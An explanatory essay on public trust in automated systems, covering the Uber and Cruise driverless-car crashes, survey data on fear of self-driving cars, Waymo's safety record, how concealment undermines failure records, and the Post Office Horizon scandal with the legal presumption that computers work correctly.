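On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on a human operator to step in. The operator had been looking at a phone, the kind of lapse Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

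On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told regulators about the collision but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the taxi moved again. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging to officials who might have missed it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators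 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later and absorbed what was left of the company.

### How drivers' fear rose and fell

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers how they feel about riding in a self-driving car. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) gives the results for 2017 and 2018. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* give the later figures for fear, and Kelley Blue Book gives the share of drivers who said in 2022 that they would trust such a car.

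| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | – |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | – |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% |
| January 2023 | 68% | – |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% |
| 2025 | about 60% | 13% |

The rise in fear in 2018 looks like a reaction to failure. In *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, Hawkins linked it to several well-known crashes, two of them fatal. But the larger rise in 2023 cannot be a reaction to the Cruise crash because, according to CBT News, AAA carried out that survey on 13–17 January, almost nine months before the crash. The first survey after the crash found slightly less fear.

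The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points. The margin for comparing two surveys of that size is about 6 points. The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be chance, but the small falls since then may be due to chance.

Some drivers may also have been thinking of a different technology. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22 percent of Americans in the 2023 survey expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. A crash involving one of these systems could make someone with that expectation more afraid of driverless taxis.

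Other surveys show that distrust continued into 2026. In February, 71 percent of American adults told Pew that they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Better understanding seems to have done little to change this. *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (Pavlov, 2026) reports that 58 percent of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43 percent two years earlier, but an index of confidence in the technology had not changed.

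Drivers' trust in partly automated cars to prevent crashes has risen, while their trust in self-driving cars has fallen, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Many people now own a car that steers and controls its speed while they watch the road, and few have ridden in one that drives itself. The partly automated cars still depend on the driver paying attention, even when bored.

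The foundation also compared answers that the same 316 drivers gave early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred a car that drives itself under some conditions, 57 percent later chose less automation. This may overstate the change, because people who start near one end of a scale have more room to move towards the middle, and half of those who first wanted almost no automation later chose more.

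### Whether Waymo's record justifies more trust

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting crashes whoever was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
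| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo has an interest in the result and had to make some debatable choices. For example, it raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo also adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

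The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Because companies must report even some minor scrapes, the researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. If the two crash rates were actually equal, the researchers must have wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes.

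The gap varied by city. Waymo had 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The evidence on deaths is also limited. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over all the miles in Waymo's record. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so we can't tell from the record how they would do on a country road in snow.

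In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that people's belief that they drive better than average is slowing the adoption of self-driving cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. A careful, sober driver may well be safer than the average, which includes people who drive drunk or half asleep. But by Waymo's figures, her injury-crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the average to match that of its cars. In a city that Waymo serves, someone who takes an ordinary taxi because she fears a crash is probably making a mistake that Parasuraman and Riley call disuse.

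Some of the people who told AAA they were afraid may have had good reason. The question did not name Waymo, and other American companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because nobody outside the company knew how far the cars had driven without a person in control. It is reasonable to distrust a company that withholds this figure, even if its cars are safe. People were also right in 2018 to fear riding in a car like Uber's test car, which needed a human to prevent a death.

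Crash rates also leave out failures that matter to other people on the road. During power cuts in San Francisco one December, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped at junctions because they could not cope without traffic lights, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* (2026). A bus passenger stuck behind one could think the cars very safe and still want fewer in the city. A low crash rate also doesn't give people a way to take control if something goes wrong, which three in four Americans want in a self-driving car, according to a survey by UT Austin.

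### Whether riding in one changes people's minds

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. In Bishop's figures, 40 percent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of people who had never tried it. J.D. Power (2024), a market research company, found that 76 percent of riders were confident in the technology, compared with 20 percent of the general public who had not ridden.

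Riding may have reassured them, or people who were already comfortable may have been the ones who chose to ride. Only 5 percent of adults in the Pew survey had taken a ride, so the very comfortable riders make up about 2 percent of all adults, while the very comfortable non-riders make up nearly 5 percent. If riding changed nobody's mind, very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride:

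ridden, among the very comfortable = 2.0 ÷ (2.0 + 4.7) = 30%

ridden, among everyone else = 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 88.4) = 3.3%

A difference that large is believable, since few people who are afraid of driverless taxis will order one. To measure the effect of a ride, researchers would need to offer free rides to randomly chosen people and compare them with people who weren't offered one.

J.D. Power also found 34 percent confidence among non-riders in cities with driverless taxis, which is harder to explain by more trusting people choosing to ride. Seeing the cars pass safely every day may raise their confidence, but companies may also have chosen cities whose residents like new technology. Familiarity has not brought widespread trust in Los Angeles, where Waymo has served the public since 2023. Most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)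 doubted the safety of these services, and only 5 percent had used one in the period the survey asked about.

YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. They seem to judge how reliable the cars are now separately from how much the cars will improve. A good local record may therefore ease their discomfort, whereas someone who thinks the technology can never be safe might dismiss that record as luck.

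### Whether one company's failure hurts its rivals

One company's failure can easily reduce trust in others when people can't tell the companies apart. Kathleen Rizk of J.D. Power told Automotive Dive that most people are not familiar with the brands of driverless taxi. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, similarly argues that the public treats AI as a single category, so careful companies lose trust when a careless one makes mistakes. This is plausible, but Trent does not compare trust in rival companies before and after a failure.

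The AAA surveys provide only indirect evidence. Fear of self-driving cars rose after the Uber crash, which suggests that distrust spread beyond Uber, but it did not rise after the Cruise crash. The Cruise crash also did not stop Waymo from expanding in the same city. California suspended Cruise but let Waymo continue, and by June 2026 Waymo had driven 82 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than anywhere except Phoenix.

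How far distrust should spread to other companies depends on what caused the failure. In 2018, other companies also relied on a person to watch the road and take over, so the inattention of Uber's operator was a warning about all of them. The fault that made a Cruise taxi pull over after hitting someone was in Cruise's software, so it was much weaker evidence about Waymo's software.

Waymo's reputation also shows why opinion and use need separate measures. In YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' general impression of the company worsened during 2026, while the share who would consider using it rose. Some people may have become interested because Waymo had reached their city, while others disliked what they saw in the news.

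### Why concealment does more damage than a fault

A malfunction tells people something about the machine, while concealment makes them doubt everything the company has reported about it. The 3 ÷ n rule works only if the company reports every failure. If it reports only a share q of them, the upper limit on its failure rate after n tasks with no reported failures becomes:

3 ÷ (q × n)

For 300 tasks with no reported failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to 2 percent if the company may be hiding half its failures, and to 10 percent if it may be hiding nine in ten. If outsiders have no idea how much the company hides, they can't set a limit from the record.

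Officials would have needed Cruise's reports to confirm any software fix that stopped its cars from moving off after hitting someone, but Cruise had just given them a misleading report. It is unclear from this case how much the concealment contributed to Cruise's collapse, since the injury was serious and the taxi service was losing money. But the misleading account was one of California's stated reasons for the suspension and also led to the criminal fine.

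Concealing failures can keep trust high until outsiders learn of them. In the meantime, the people harmed by the failures may get the blame.

### How Horizon's errors became criminal charges

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Most British post offices are small branches run by self-employed managers called subpostmasters. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the manager counted less, the system showed a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the manager to repay it.

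Faults in the software could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In one case, the screen froze while a manager was recording an £8,000 cash transfer, and each further press of the Enter key recorded it again. After four presses in all, the system showed £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Some managers who could not explain a shortfall repaid it from savings or borrowed from relatives. Others signed accounts saying the cash was there, because they had to complete the accounts to keep trading. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft. It brought most of the prosecutions itself, without going through the police or the public prosecution service, although it was also the supposed victim and owned the disputed records.

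About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report. The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal, and heard from at least 59 others who had considered suicide. Its summary, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), describes people who lost small sums, people who went to prison, and some who died before they received compensation.

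### Who knew, and why the complaints changed nothing

The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses or gains (*No ordinary scandal*, 2025). Williams also concluded that senior and more junior Post Office staff "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). In public, the Post Office kept insisting that the system was reliable.

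The complaints should have lowered official trust in Horizon, but the Post Office treated each shortfall as evidence against the manager. In terms of the Beta model, Horizon's failure count never rose, however often the software failed. Guilty pleas then seemed to confirm that the software had been right, but some innocent managers had pleaded guilty to false accounting so that prosecutors would drop a theft charge that made prison more likely.

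The complaints also arrived one at a time. Many managers remembered helpline staff telling them that nobody else was having trouble. Each manager saw only her own branch, while the Post Office and Fujitsu could see the same problems appearing elsewhere. The managers saw the harm most clearly but had no say in whether Horizon stayed in use. The people who made that decision would have faced embarrassment and large compensation claims if they had admitted the faults. In a statement by the Post Office (2025), its chair, Nigel Railton, acknowledged that it "did not listen to postmasters".

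Even an official who honestly believed that Horizon was almost always right should have doubted the prosecutions. Suppose that 10,000 branches each complete 12 sets of accounts a year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in only 1 set in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If 18 managers a year really steal, then:

share of shortfalls caused by software = 12 ÷ (12 + 18) = 40%

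These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for a good alarm that detects a rare danger. A system can be right 99.99 percent of the time and still be wrong in a large share of the cases that reach a court, because accounts that balance don't lead to court cases.

The managers made progress when more than 500 of them combined their evidence and sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on one day in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds more.

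### The presumption that computers work correctly

The law made it harder for accused managers to defend themselves. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule while Horizon was spreading through the country's post offices. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had concluded that the rule "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette.

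The presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt a computer, and defendants can in theory challenge it. But subpostmasters needed evidence from error records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, and often didn't know what to ask for. Probable Futures, a research group that responded to the government's request for views, argues that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove a system is reliable.

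The government asked for views on reform in January 2025, and warned in its press release that a duty to prove that every device works correctly could slow criminal cases, including rape cases that depend on digital evidence. In a submission quoted by Computer Weekly, the British Computer Society called the presumption increasingly unfit. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who had long campaigned for reform, proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would update regularly.

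A narrower rule could address much of the government's concern. A text message on a phone records what somebody wrote, while a Horizon shortfall was the result of a calculation. The government suggested that the law might treat the two differently. The rule could require prosecutors who rely on a calculation to disclose the system's known faults and let the defence examine its records. Prosecutors would not have to prove that every phone works. Such a rule would have helped the subpostmasters only if the Post Office had obeyed it, so courts would also need to penalise prosecutors who withhold records.

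Reform has been slow. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, written after the inquiry's first volume, says that the presumption still applied and calls for urgent change. It also mentions the cover-up of a fault in the courts' own software that had made evidence disappear. In September 2026, the government's website still listed its call for evidence as closed, the label it uses before it publishes an outcome. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the inquiry's findings would not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for them before recommending criminal charges.
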